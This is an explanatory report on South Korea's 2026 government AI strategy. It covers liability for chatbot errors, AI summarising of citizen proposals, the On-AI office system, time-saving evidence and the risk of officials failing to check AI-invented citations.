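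A tired consultant misinforms one caller, but if one of the tax service's 3,000 scripted answers is wrong, everyone who asks that question hears the same mistake. In May 2024 that would have been an average of about 350 callers per answer, and far more for a popular question. But the agency can correct the script once for everyone, and because its system recognises callers' phone numbers, it could also ring back the people it misinformed.

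### Who bears the loss

In South Korea, the person who believed a government AI assistant's wrong answer usually bears the consequences. If an assistant tells a shop owner that an expense is deductible, and the tax office later disallows it and adds a penalty, the owner has two legal arguments, neither of them strong.

Article 12 of the General Act on Public Administration, a 2021 statute, requires agencies to protect people's justified and reasonable trust in the administration unless that would seriously harm the public interest or someone else's. Under the Supreme Court's demanding test, the agency must have stated an official position, the citizen must have trusted it without being at fault and acted on it, and the agency must then have gone back on it and harmed the citizen. Phone advice tends to fail the first requirement, because the Tax Tribunal has repeatedly treated answers from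 the tax service's call centre as guidance, not the agency's official position. The Supreme Court has also held that believing an official's mistaken explanation does not by itself excuse a taxpayer from a penalty if the explanation plainly contradicted the law. If a human consultant's answer doesn't bind the agency, a chatbot's answer with a warning underneath probably won't either.

The second argument is for damages. Under Article 2 of the State Compensation Act, the state pays when an official, or a private person carrying out public duties, unlawfully harms someone, whether intentionally or negligently. Because a chatbot is neither an official nor a private person, the shop owner would have to show that a person's negligence led to the answer, such as a failure to load the new rules or to fix a fault that other users had reported. The agency would hold most of the evidence.

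Responsibility is harder to assign for AI for All because private companies will run it. At a parliamentary hearing on 23 October 2026, the opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-kyom asked Bae, the science minister, who would pay if the service misinformed an older person about claiming the basic pension. 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"* report that Kim cited an opinion from the National Assembly's research service that the state could hardly compensate users directly. Kim added that people might expect it to because the government leads the project. Bae answered that each service has an operator, however many models it uses, and promised to make the companies' shares of responsibility clear. His answer gives users someone to sue, but it doesn't help much if the operator's terms exclude liability or if the fault lay in data that a ministry supplied.

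In the best-known ruling from abroad, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, published on another page of its website, did not allow this. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The Markup reported that a New York official who worked on MyCity alluded to the case and insisted, "That can't happen to government."

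A government can also be held responsible for what its chatbot tells people, though the remedy would have to be different. The airline decision isn't binding in South Korea. An airline is also free to honour a discount it misdescribed, but a welfare office can't pay a benefit that the statute doesn't allow, whatever its chatbot told the applicant. The state could instead waive penalties and compensate people for what they lost by relying on the answer, without requiring them to prove negligence.

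Cost is a weak objection to this. If one in ten of the 31,800 wrong answers above cost somebody 100,000 won, the total would be 318 million won, while the tax service says it saved at least 7.6 billion won by not hiring. Both assumptions are guesses, and a few large losses could change the total, but the reported savings would cover a total 20 times as large. Claimants would need proof of what the assistant told them, so the operator would have to keep the conversation and the version of the rules the assistant used.

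### People who need a person

The government makes a serious case that AI can help people at any hour and in more languages. A staffed office that closes at six is of little use to someone who works all day or whose Korean is poor. The tax line also shows that AI can help people without smartphones, because callers need only an ordinary phone.

김 of Seoul Shinmun reports that Kakao's version of the AI national secretary has a voice function for people who struggle with digital services. Voice can help blind users, but deaf users need text or sign language, and the software may not understand someone with slurred speech, even when they try to correct it. The MyCity auditors warned that a chatbot so sensitive to wording might disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people using a second language.

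The limited Korean survey evidence shows a strong preference for phone contact over AI chatbots. *42% of subscription services lack phone support* (Son, 2026) reports that 46.5% of consumers in a survey preferred to contact customer services by phone, while 4.1% preferred an AI chatbot. The survey concerned private subscription services, where the problem is often getting a refund, so the gap may be smaller for questions about filing dates. The Interior Ministry's survey of electronic government services, *2024년 전자정부서비스 이용실태조사 요약보고서*, covers 4,000 people aged 16 to 74. It therefore can't show how well people aged 75 or over, who are the most likely to depend on a counter or a phone call, are coping.

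The August announcement did not call for closing counters or call centres, but pressure to do so would come later, from budgets. The Korea Student Aid Foundation, which handles state scholarships and student loans, introduced automated calls to customers and reported that 91.5% of borrowers behind on repayments had needed no human contact. That figure covers calls the foundation made to deliver a message, which is much easier than answering a question from someone in difficulty. Seven months after the full introduction, the foundation advertised a new call-centre contract that would cut regular counsellors from 199 to 148 and move the centre from Seoul to Daegu. In Bizhankook's *Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs*, counsellors complain of more work and of abuse from callers who had struggled to reach a person. The counsellors have jobs to protect, but the staffing figures come from the foundation's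 own notice.

AI can also create work for the remaining staff. Edaily's *"챗GPT는 아니라던데?" 따지고…'AI 비서' 시켜 무한 전화 민원* (2026) describes an official at a Seoul community centre who returned a subsidy application because the documents were incomplete. The applicant argued back with an answer from a chatbot. When the answer comes from the government's own assistant, applicants will have a better reason to argue, and counter staff will have to resolve the dispute.

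The pilot would add between 44 and 110 complaint managers across its 22 localities, based on the numbers planned for each. They would help with complicated cases there, but they won't replace a call centre. A stronger safeguard would let callers switch from the AI to a person at any point and have each agency publish how long those callers wait. An agency that publishes only a combined connection rate, like the tax service's 98%, could halve its staff without changing that figure.

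## How is AI meant to bring public opinion into policy?

Citizens will be able to submit proposals on Square for Everyone (모두의 광장), a platform planned under the strategy. They will also be able to debate policies there, according to 최 of ETNews. The AI's review of the proposals is meant to help ministries make decisions, according to 김's article in HuffPost Korea.

The Interior Ministry demonstrated an AI tool for submitting proposals at a government innovation fair that opened in Goyang, near Seoul, on 25 November 2026. Visitors could leave a proposal by voice or photograph, and the AI tidied it and filled in gaps. A staff member told Financial News that people used to give up on ideas because they had to write them out. The ministry had not announced a date for a full launch.

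The published accounts of the plan leave out most of the rules. They don't explain whether users must prove who they are, whether one person can file a hundred proposals, or whether 10,000 similar proposals count for more than one. They also don't mention any duty to reply to proposals.

Existing law may require agencies to answer submissions to the Square. Article 26 of the constitution obliges the state to examine written petitions, and the Petition Act normally gives an agency 90 days to report the result. A separate decree on citizens' proposals gives agencies a month to decide whether to adopt one. People who write to the Square are owed an answer if their submission counts as a petition or a formal proposal, but probably not if it counts as a comment.

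### Korea's earlier platforms

The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission has long run e-People (국민신문고), a site for complaints and proposals. President Moon Jae-in's government added Gwanghwamun 1st Street in 2017 to collect ideas for the new administration, and then a petition page on the presidential office's website. A petition that gained 200,000 supporters in 30 days received an official answer. Citizens posted roughly a million petitions in under five years, and fewer than 300 got an answer by reaching that threshold.

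The petition page closed when Moon left office in May 2022. That July, President Yoon's office put ten proposals online, let the public vote for them by pressing "like", and promised to take up the top three. It dropped the plan after finding duplicate votes, which had left the ten proposals with almost equal totals.

The first Square for Everyone opened in June 2025, two weeks after Lee took office. The National Planning Committee, which was writing the new government's programme, ran it. According to Asia Economy's *I Can Propose Policies Myself*, committee spokesperson Cho Seung-rae contrasted it with Gwanghwamun 1st Street, which had adopted proposals according to likes and recommendations. He said the new site would process suggestions with AI and big data and hold debates on set topics.

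The 2025 site's influence is better measured by how many of the 123 national tasks changed because of a proposal than by the number of submissions. Even that is hard to establish, since a task that matches a proposal may have come from Lee's manifesto. Getting proposals used was also easier for the 2025 site than for its permanent successor, because they went to one committee that wanted them and had a deadline for using them. The permanent platform has to send them to dozens of ministries that didn't request them.

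| Platform | What earned a proposal attention | What the government offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e-People | Submission to the responsible agency | Individual handling |
| Gwanghwamun 1st Street, 2017 | Likes and recommendations | Possible adoption |
| Presidential petitions, 2017–2022 | 200,000 supporters in 30 days | An official answer |
| Presidential office vote, 2022 | Likes | Action on the top three, later dropped |
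| Square for Everyone, 2025 | AI processing and debates on set topics | Possible use in the new government's programme |
| Square for Everyone, planned | AI review | Not announced |

The idea of a permanent, single platform predates the August strategy. Asia Business Daily reported that the December 2025 innovation strategy included a plan to combine separate agencies' participation sites into one for the whole government. OECD's *Korea's Open Policy Lab* (2026) explains the need for one by citing a working group of about 30 officials, researchers and technology companies, which had mapped the existing channels and found that they weren't connected to the agencies concerned. The group wanted a legal basis for an integrated system, clearer rules on sharing data, and arrangements for feedback and evaluation. The OECD took its account from the Korean institute that supports the lab, which makes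 the paper's praise for the lab less persuasive, but the institute had little reason to exaggerate the problems with the existing channels.

The government has since opened more channels. On 29 July 2026 the presidential office announced a system for re-examining e-People proposals that had never become policy, according to Edaily. This is consistent with Lee's repeated comparison of complaints to a treasure trove, reported by the news agency Newspim, and suggests that the ordinary process misses good ideas. The Interior Ministry has meanwhile started a series of public debates on everyday policy, called Discussion for Everyone (모두의 토론회).

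### From 1,000 comments to one summary

The ministry has not described the Square's software in detail. Such tools usually remove duplicates, group the rest by theme, summarise each theme and send the result to the responsible office.

Suppose a city wants its buses to stop taking cash, and 1,000 people comment. Of these, 600 like the idea because boarding would be quicker, and 370 worry about older passengers who don't use cards. The other 30 point out that a woman hiding from a violent husband may share a bank account with him, so her card payments could show him which buses she takes.

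Twelve of the 30 comments use wording copied from a women's shelter. The software removes the duplicates and keeps one copy, leaving 19 comments. If it also removes 189 copies from the other groups, 800 comments remain in total.

To group comments by theme, the software converts each one into a vector, as the consultation services probably will with questions, and groups comments with similar vectors. Operators often set a minimum size to keep the list of themes short. With a minimum of 3%, the original 30 comments out of 1,000 would just have qualified as a theme. But 19 out of 800 is 2.4%, so the software puts them under "other" or adds them to the nearest large theme, which is people who have difficulty with cards.

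Even if the objection is kept as a theme, the summary can still leave it out. A 500-word summary that gave each theme space in proportion to its size would give this one 15 words. It might use only five, "Some respondents raised privacy concerns", which would not tell an official about the husband.

The transport department receives the whole batch of comments, including an objection that officials who protect victims of domestic violence would understand better. Herald Business' *AI to Instantly Handle Intake, Department Routing, and Response Direction* describes a system announced by Park Woon-ki, the incoming mayor of Seoul's Seodaemun-gu district, that would automate this routing and suggest the direction of the reply. A misread comment could then get a reply based on the same misreading.

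The feature shown at Goyang creates a risk earlier in the process, because an AI that tidies a proposal before its author submits it may replace an unusual, specific complaint with a more familiar one. The author should be able to see both versions, and the ministry should keep the original.

Software that misfiled only these 30 of the 1,000 comments would still be 97% accurate. Losing them matters because a consultation, unlike a vote, needs only one person to spot a real problem. In this case, the city could fix the problem by selling anonymous prepaid cards.

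Officials can guard against the loss fairly cheaply by reading a random sample of the original comments. If a share p of the comments contains the objection, the chance that a sample of n comments misses it altogether is roughly:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 3% of comments raise an objection, a random sample of 50 comments will miss it about 22% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 5%. An official can read 100 short comments in an hour or two, but still has to recognise the objection as new. Finding rarer objections requires a bigger sample.

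### Tests in Britain and Taiwan

The UK government has compared a similar tool, Consult, with human analysts. Its Incubator for AI, which builds software for the civil service, developed Consult to find themes in consultation responses. In 2025, the Scottish government used it on more than 2,000 responses about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. The UK government reported that Consult found nearly the same themes as officials did.

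Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which is too short to have read all the responses, since it allows only about 1.6 seconds for each.

These results are encouraging for the 600 and the 370 in the bus example, but they are weaker evidence about the 30, because two lists of main themes can match even when rare comments are misplaced. Before launch, the Interior Ministry could run a better test by planting a few distinct objections in a large set of comments and counting how many reach the final summary.

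Taiwan has tried a method that relies less on interpreting text. From 2015, volunteers and officials ran vTaiwan, an online process for discussing new laws. In a debate about Uber, they used software called Polis. Participants wrote short statements and marked other people's as "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They couldn't reply to each other, which removed much of the incentive to quarrel. Polis grouped people by how they voted, then looked for statements that drew support across the groups.

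This makes a sizeable minority visible as a group, however its members word their views, though thirty people in a thousand might still be too few to form a group. By 2018 vTaiwan had covered 26 issues, and by its organisers' count the government had acted on about 80% of them. Most of the issues concerned technology, an area where ministries wanted advice, and the government was free to ignore the results. A Korean platform that accepts proposals on any subject probably wouldn't reach 80%.

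### Would it make citizens the owners?

The best argument for Yun's claim that AI will make the people the true owners of government is that it could give every proposal a hearing. Several earlier platforms used likes or signatures to decide which proposals got attention, which favoured people who could mobilise a crowd. A farmer with a good idea about drainage had little chance of getting as much support as a fan club. If AI can examine every proposal, the farmer's will get the same reading as one from a national association. The farmer can dictate it instead of having to write official Korean, and can use the system to check whether a scheme already exists. People could then influence the government between elections without a lobbyist or 200,000 signatures.

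This is a strong argument that more people would get a hearing. Ownership requires more, because an owner can also insist on an answer.

Even the fair hearing depends on who sends the proposals. In 2017 the US communications regulator, the FCC, received more than 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies generated 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student on the other side generated 7.7 million.

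Software can remove crude copies, but language models can produce a thousand different versions of one opinion. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments to a US government consultation on a health programme in Idaho. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. People whom Weiss asked to tell such comments from human ones did no better than chance, and Weiss was using a model that is now primitive. (He told the agency, so that it could discard them.)

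Detecting machine-written text would be pointless on the Square because the platform's own AI rewrites what honest users submit. The ministry would do better to verify users' identities and count people rather than submissions. South Korea is well placed to do this because most adults already prove who they are online through their mobile phones. A real-name system might deter people with complaints about an employer or a local office, so the platform could verify users but withhold their names from the ministry that receives the proposal.

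An identity check won't stop real people from organising, nor should it. The shelter in the bus example organised a campaign, and its objection was the most useful one. Reporting both how many people hold a view and how many distinct arguments they make for it would let officials recognise a campaign without dismissing it.

Nor will an identity check make participants representative. Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving each participant a weight:

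weight = group's share of the population / group's share of participants

If people over 70 were 15% of adults but 3% of users, weighting would count each of those users five times. But they are probably more confident with technology than other people over 70, whose views would still be missing. Weighting makes sense for estimating how many people support a policy. An open platform is better used for finding ideas and problems, where it still matters who is missing, but less.

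A smaller group with time to think is better suited to making a judgement on the public's behalf, particularly if the organisers select it to resemble the population. South Korea was running such an exercise in the autumn of 2026. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) reports that 200 citizens would discuss what the state should guarantee people as AI spreads. According to iNews24, expert presentations and discussion would take place in September and October, followed by a set of proposals in early November and final recommendations by the end of the year, after a committee review.

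### The freedom to ignore the result

Ministries have good reasons to reject many proposals. Some proposals are unaffordable or illegal, and others would help one group by harming another. But an official can also ignore a good proposal because it is inconvenient, and AI may make this easier by writing a polite reply to everyone.

The ministry has made large promises about participation before. Jo, in *Increasing Public Participation in Government and Local Government Policy and Budget Decisions*, reports an earlier plan for a nation in which "participation becomes a daily habit and proposals become policies". Agencies would publish in advance a list of the policies open to public participation. An independent review was unimpressed by another of the ministry's projects from those years. Open Government Partnership's *Open Communication Forum* records low ambition and marginal early results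 for that forum, part of Korea's 2018–2020 plan. (The partnership is an international body in which governments make commitments on openness and reviewers assess them.)

South Korea has also shown that a government can bind itself to a decision made by citizens. Moon had campaigned to stop the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, but in 2017 he left the question to a citizens' panel and promised to respect its conclusion. After studying the arguments, 59.5% of the 471 participants favoured finishing the reactors, and the government resumed construction. This worked because the panel had a single question to answer and the government committed to the result before knowing it.

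No ministry could make the same promise about every proposal on the Square, but it could promise to publish the main themes and the rare objections, with its decision on each and the reasons. The planned basic act on citizen participation could include a duty to give reasons. The farmer could then contest those reasons if the ministry had misunderstood the idea about drainage.

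## What work will AI do inside the ministries?

The officials who decide on citizens' proposals are also getting AI for the rest of their work. On-AI, the work-management system for central government, was running in 25 agencies by 13 October 2026, according to 김 of Seoul Shinmun. It is further along than most of the strategy because the Interior Ministry began testing it nine months before the Cabinet report. (It is easy to confuse with AI-ON, a separate programme described in Herald Business' *Ministry integrating administrative data, building AI-friendly platform*, through which the Ministry of Planning and Budget will use AI to draw up and manage the budget.)

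### What On-AI does

On-AI combines an office suite with a chatbot on the government's internal network. The suite covers email, messaging, file storage and video meetings. Asia Business Daily's *Selected as the Official Collaboration Tool for "OnAI* reports that agencies choose between two commercial products, Naver Works and Samsung SDS's Brity Works, which became the official options on 30 April 2026. The chatbot checks laws, drafts reports, searches and summarises documents, and writes up meetings.

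Much of the task management is passing work up and down a hierarchy. Officials used to move a file from the internal network to the external one, email it to a phone, and then often forward it through a commercial messenger such as Telegram. In the new process described in Asia Business Daily's *Even Document Transfers Were Difficult... Rigid Government Administration Transformed by AI*, a supervisor on a business trip opens the report on a phone and sends back instructions. Officials need a mobile government ID to log in to the app, which blocks screenshots.

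The AI models come from a shared platform that the Science and Interior Ministries built in 2025 with companies including Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud, according to iNews24. Digital Today reports that the platform gives central and local government access to models from several private companies, along with training data, development tools and graphics processors. The ministries should therefore be able to switch to a better model without changing the software that officials use.

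Suppose an official has to draft a notice changing who can get a youth employment subsidy. The chatbot could find the statute and the decree, point out that the decree sets the age limit at 34, summarise last year's notice and draft a two-page report. The official still chooses what to recommend, and a superior approves it. As with the consultation services, the chatbot could rely on outdated text. Money Today's *Government pushes for more 'AI development'* (2026) reports that ministries have trouble paying for the necessary updates after the development money ends.

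The Interior Ministry aims for one AI tool that supports officials' work to reach only 80% accuracy in retrieving supporting documents in 2027, according to the Financial News report *공무원 3만3천명이 쓰는 '온AI'… 성과측정 없이 양에만 집중* (최, 2026). At that rate, one search in five would still fail, so officials can't assume that a linked source is the right one.

There is a good case for On-AI even if it saves little time, because officials were already using chatbots, and a government tool at least keeps their drafts on a network the government controls. In a 2025 survey of Gwangju officials, 47.7% used generative AI at work, according to Smart City Korea's *Gwangju City, Survey on Employee Generative AI Utilization… 47.7% Job Application Rate* (2025). Of those users, 94% used ChatGPT, 63.5% relied on free services and about 71% used AI to write reports.

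### From a pilot to 47 agencies

The pilot began in November 2025 and lasted about three months. About 9,500 officials used Naver Works, and the government adopted it after assessing its functions, security and convenience, Digital Today reports. Those criteria are sensible for choosing office software, but they don't measure whether officials did more or better work with it.

| Date in 2026 | Central agencies using On-AI |
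| --- | --- |
| 30 April | 4, at the launch of the mobile service |
| 21 July | 9 |
| September | 20 |
| 13 October | 25 |
| End of December | 47 (target) |

The July figure comes from 강 (2026), in *공공 업무플랫폼 '온AI' 확산 속도…삼성SDS·네이버, 47개 기관 놓고 경쟁*, and the September figure from 최 of Financial News. The ministry added 16 agencies in the 12 weeks to 13 October, then had about 11 weeks to add another 22, which meant working about 50% faster. The year-end target was still in place on 6 December. It is achievable, since installing the same system gets easier with practice, but a December rush would leave little time for training.

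Usage is harder to judge than installation. 최 reports that the 20 agencies had about 33,300 monthly users in September, and that between 70% and 80% of staff in each agency used the system. But 이데일리's *‘공무원 AI’ 확산 속도 내지만…주무부처 접속률 40%* (2026) reports that the Interior Ministry's own weekly login rate averaged about 40%.

Both figures can be right, because an official who logs in once a month counts towards the monthly figure but appears in only one week out of four. If the Interior Ministry's monthly rate is about 75%, only a little over half of its monthly users log in during a typical week. That would be respectable for a new tool but odd for the ministry in charge of an office suite that includes email. Many of its staff may still use the older systems. Neither figure separates people who used the AI from people who only opened a message.

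### Systems for particular agencies

The strategy also covers specialised systems, whose outputs matter more to the public than better-organised reports do. The table separates what the AI would produce from what people would still decide. The descriptions of the drug and building systems are inferred from how officials do this work today.

| System | What the AI produces | What officials decide | Stage by early December 2026 |
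| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug review, Ministry of Food and Drug Safety | Summaries, comparisons and draft questions for the manufacturer | Whether the benefits justify approval, and for which patients | Announced |
| Building permits, Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport | A check of plans against the rules | Whether to grant the permit | Announced; a related permits project began in June |
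| Korean weather and climate model | Forecast maps of temperature, wind and rain | Whether to issue a warning | Announced |
| Wildfire spread, Interior Ministry and Korea Forest Service | A map of where the fire is likely to go | Whom to evacuate and where to send crews | In use |

**Drug review.** An application for a new medicine can run to many thousands of pages on how the company makes it, what it does in animals and how patients fared in trials. Software that finds every mention of liver damage and compares the counts across trials would save a reviewer days. The danger is that its summary will leave out a case, which a reviewer who reads only the summary won't notice. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and within weeks employees told CNN that it had invented studies. An invented study is fairly easy to catch because a reviewer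 can look for it, but a missing patient is harder to spot.

The company 42Maru is already building another AI project for the food and drug ministry, according to ZDNet Korea. It is probably the one on the safety of products that people take or put on their bodies, one of the ten everyday-life projects in Shin & Kim's *국민 체감 AI 서비스 확산을 위한 「AI 민생 10대 프로젝트」 본격 착수* (2026). If so, it mainly informs the public and isn't used to decide which medicines reach the market.

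**Building permits.** Many building rules are arithmetic, which makes them suitable for automation. One is the floor-area ratio:

floor-area ratio = total floor area above ground / area of the site × 100%

A four-storey building with 110 square metres on each floor, on a 200-square-metre site, has a floor area ratio of 440/200, or 220%. That is legal under a national ceiling of 250% but illegal in a city whose ordinance sets the limit at 200%. The software must therefore find the right local rule as well as read the drawings correctly.

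City, county and district offices issue most permits, so the land ministry would be building a tool for officials it doesn't employ. Some of their decisions also require judgment, such as whether a design is acceptable beside a historic site. Hwang of the Korea Research Institute for Local Administration notes that officials often adapt rules to the case in front of them, and argues that the debate about AI has neglected who is responsible for the resulting decisions. In June 2026 the Science Ministry launched ten projects, including one on integrated permits. That project may be the start of the building-permit tool, though "permits" covers much more than buildings.

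**Weather and climate.** The Korea Meteorological Administration has run its own conventional forecasting model since 2020. Such models solve the equations of physics for millions of points in the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer. An AI model learns from decades of past weather instead. In the design that Google DeepMind used for its GraphCast model, the software takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the next state:

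x(t + 6h) = f(x(t), x(t − 6h))

It then feeds the prediction back in and repeats the step until it reaches the target day. GraphCast, published in 2023, made a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading European physics model on about 90% of the measures its developers tested.

Weather models trained to keep their average error small are weak at predicting extremes, which people most need to know about. If heavy rain could fall in either of two valleys, such a model tends to predict moderate rain in both. Forecasters who understand this can look at several possible forecasts before deciding on a flood warning. A Korean model could account for local mountains and coasts more closely than a global one does, but its developers will have to show that it predicts rare downpours and not only ordinary weather.

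Wildfire prediction is the clearest case in the strategy of AI doing something that officials couldn't do before. 최 reports that the Interior Ministry and the Forest Service can now predict a fire's spread within six minutes, at least 90% faster than before, so the old method must have taken up to an hour or so. The fire that started in Uiseong, in the south-east, in March 2025 advanced at up to 8.2 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a fire travels about 800 metres in six minutes, but a forecast that takes an hour describes land that has already burned.

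Speed isn't accuracy, though. One way to measure accuracy is to divide the area that both the forecast and the fire covered by the area that either covered. If the forecast covers 10 square kilometres, the fire burns 12, and 8 of them overlap, the score is 8/14, or 0.57. Even this hides what matters most, because the 4 square kilometres that burned without a warning could cost lives, while the 2 that the forecast wrongly included cost some people an unnecessary night in a gym. The government should publish both errors for each large fire. (Gyeonggi Province has a system for a different problem. It estimates where a large fire is likely to break out.)

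The Labour Ministry's 2027 budget proposal includes 3.8 billion won for an assistant that analyses accident records, laws and risk data to support workplace-safety inspections, according to Money Today. The Ministry of Personnel Management is automating work for the committee that disciplines officials, and hopes AI agents will cut processing time for reviews by at least 30%. Discipline cases can end careers, so faster reviews are an improvement only if they are at least as fair as current ones.

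### How much time do officials save?

The best-known estimate of how much time AI saves officials comes from a UK trial. From September to December 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time, and that 82% didn't want to give the tool up.

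There was no comparison group, and the minutes were the users' own estimates. The UK's Department for Business and Trade studied 1,000 licences more closely over much the same period. It gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, then used surveys, diaries, interviews and observed tasks. Its evaluation, published in 2025, found that 72% of users were satisfied, but users averaged only about one Copilot request per working day. In the observed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately.

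The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. It had collected little data on productivity, so this is weak evidence that the tool didn't help, but it is a good reason not to treat the 26 minutes saved as extra output.

Two newer studies, one in government and one in business, compared workers who had Copilot with workers who didn't. In an evaluation published in 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions, the UK's largest benefits agency, estimated from staff reports that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used software records instead. Companies gave Copilot to a random half of 7,137 office workers for six months. Those with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email on average, or about 16 minutes a day, while their time in meetings hardly changed. Some of the researchers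 worked for Microsoft, but because the study used random assignment and automatic records, wishful thinking is much less likely to have distorted its results than those of a survey.

So the saving is probably real, but somewhat below the headline figure. All these trials used tools from 2024 or early 2025. The models available in December 2026 are far better, particularly at spreadsheets and long tasks, so the savings may now be much larger if On-AI offers models of that quality.

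People also misjudge their own speed. In 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 real tasks, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Programmers' tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% figure is out of date, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their own speed. They may remember how quickly AI produced a draft and forget how long they spent correcting it.

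Even a correctly measured time saving may not reach the public. If an official spends three hours drafting a permit decision that then waits five days for signatures, halving the drafting time gets the applicant an answer only an hour and a half sooner. Officials may also spend the saved time writing longer reports, which somebody else has to read. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the researchers found no significant effect on their hours or pay.

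Korea could produce an impressive but misleading estimate of its own by multiplying 26 minutes a day by On-AI's 33,300 monthly users, which gives about 14,400 hours a day, the equivalent of 1,800 full-time officials. Many of those users don't log in every day, and a ministry can't transfer 6% of an official's working time to another office.

최 found no government-wide system for measuring what On-AI and similar projects achieve. The same article describes a report of 30 November 2026 in which the OECD urges governments to record performance before introducing AI and to measure service quality, fairness and public trust as well as time. Japan's Digital Agency already has each ministry report whether its generative AI systems have a numerical target, a qualitative one or none. South Korea's Interior Ministry could time how long agencies take to answer the same kinds of request before and after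 they get On-AI. It could also compare agencies that have On-AI with those that don't, but only until all 47 have it.

### Rulings that did not exist

In 2025 an investigator at Yongin Dongbu Police Station, south of Seoul, used ChatGPT while writing up a decision not to send a child-abuse complaint to prosecutors. The decision cited court rulings that did not exist. A complainant can object to such a decision, which sends the case to prosecutors, but people are less likely to object when they read in a police document that the courts have already settled the point. Investigators were later reminded to check what AI gives them, but it isn't clear that much else changed.

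A British case shows that the head of an organization can be unaware that it used AI. West Midlands Police supported a ban on visiting fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv with a report that mentioned a match between the club and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of parliament that the force hadn't used AI. In January 2026 he admitted that the error had come from Copilot, and he retired within days.

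On-AI's retrieval of official text should make such mistakes rarer, and software can catch the crudest ones. South Korean case numbers follow a fixed format of a year, a code for the type of case and a serial number, so a program can look up every case number in a draft and flag those it can't find. This works well for Supreme Court rulings, but many lower-court rulings aren't freely available, so the program would sometimes flag real cases.

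A real case number attached to a sentence the court never wrote would pass this test, as would a real ruling that a later one has overturned. Someone still has to open the ruling and read the relevant paragraph, which takes a few minutes and is the work the tool seemed to make unnecessary. In the British business department's evaluation, 22% of users said they had noticed Copilot inventing something, but it is not known how many inventions went unnoticed.

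### Why people stop checking

Checking is dull, and it gets duller as the AI improves. An official who finds a mistake in every third draft reads carefully. After 200 clean drafts in a row, the same official starts skimming, quite reasonably, because careful reading has stopped paying off. The number of errors that get through depends on both the tool and the reader:

errors that get through = drafts × share with an error × (1 − share of errors caught)

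If 5% of 1,000 drafts contain an error and the official catches 80% of those errors, 10 get through. Suppose a better model reduces the share to 2%, but the official relaxes and catches only 40%. Then 12 get through, slightly more than before.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua found this pattern in an experiment with 181 recruiters who assessed job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. But in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and didn't find that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a national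 scandal over an algorithm that had helped to wrongly accuse parents of benefit fraud.

The chain of approvals in a Korean ministry adds another difficulty, because a junior official drafts a report, several superiors approve it in turn, and each can assume that somebody else checked the sources. In April 2026, the Ministry of Personnel Management announced rules that would help. Reports must name their authors and co-authors and record the feedback they received, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Streamlines Approval Process and Strengthens Accountability*. The same plan cuts the number of approval steps, so fewer people will look at each draft, but it will be clearer who was supposed to check it.

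An official can put their name on a report without opening its sources, so the rules should require more where a mistake could hurt someone. For any document that affects a person's rights, On-AI could block final approval until the drafter has opened each ruling or statute cited and marked the passage that supports the point. The record should also show which parts AI drafted, so that a superior knows what to check. For judgements such as a disciplinary penalty, the official could write down a provisional view before seeing the AI's suggestion, which would make it harder to adopt the suggestion without thinking.

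Applying these rules to every internal memo would use up most of the time On-AI saves. A wrong date in the minutes of a staff meeting does little harm. For routine work, an agency could have a second person check a random sample, and occasionally plant a false citation in a training draft to see who finds it. If officials catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the agency can estimate the last term in the formula at 75%, and has reason to act if that figure falls the next year.

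## How will 20,000 AI-skilled officials be trained, and what will they build?

On-AI gives officials software that companies built. The Interior Ministry also wants officials to build their own software, and plans to certify 20,000 of them as AI Champions by 2030. An AI Champion is an in-house specialist who uses AI to solve problems in an agency's daily work and helps colleagues do the same.

MLex's *South Korea unveils AI reskilling plans for public-sector workers* (2025) reported the target of 20,000 AI-skilled officials on 24 September 2025, eleven months before Yun presented the strategy to the Cabinet. These officials would be 2% of staff at government agencies and public organisations, which implies a workforce of about a million.

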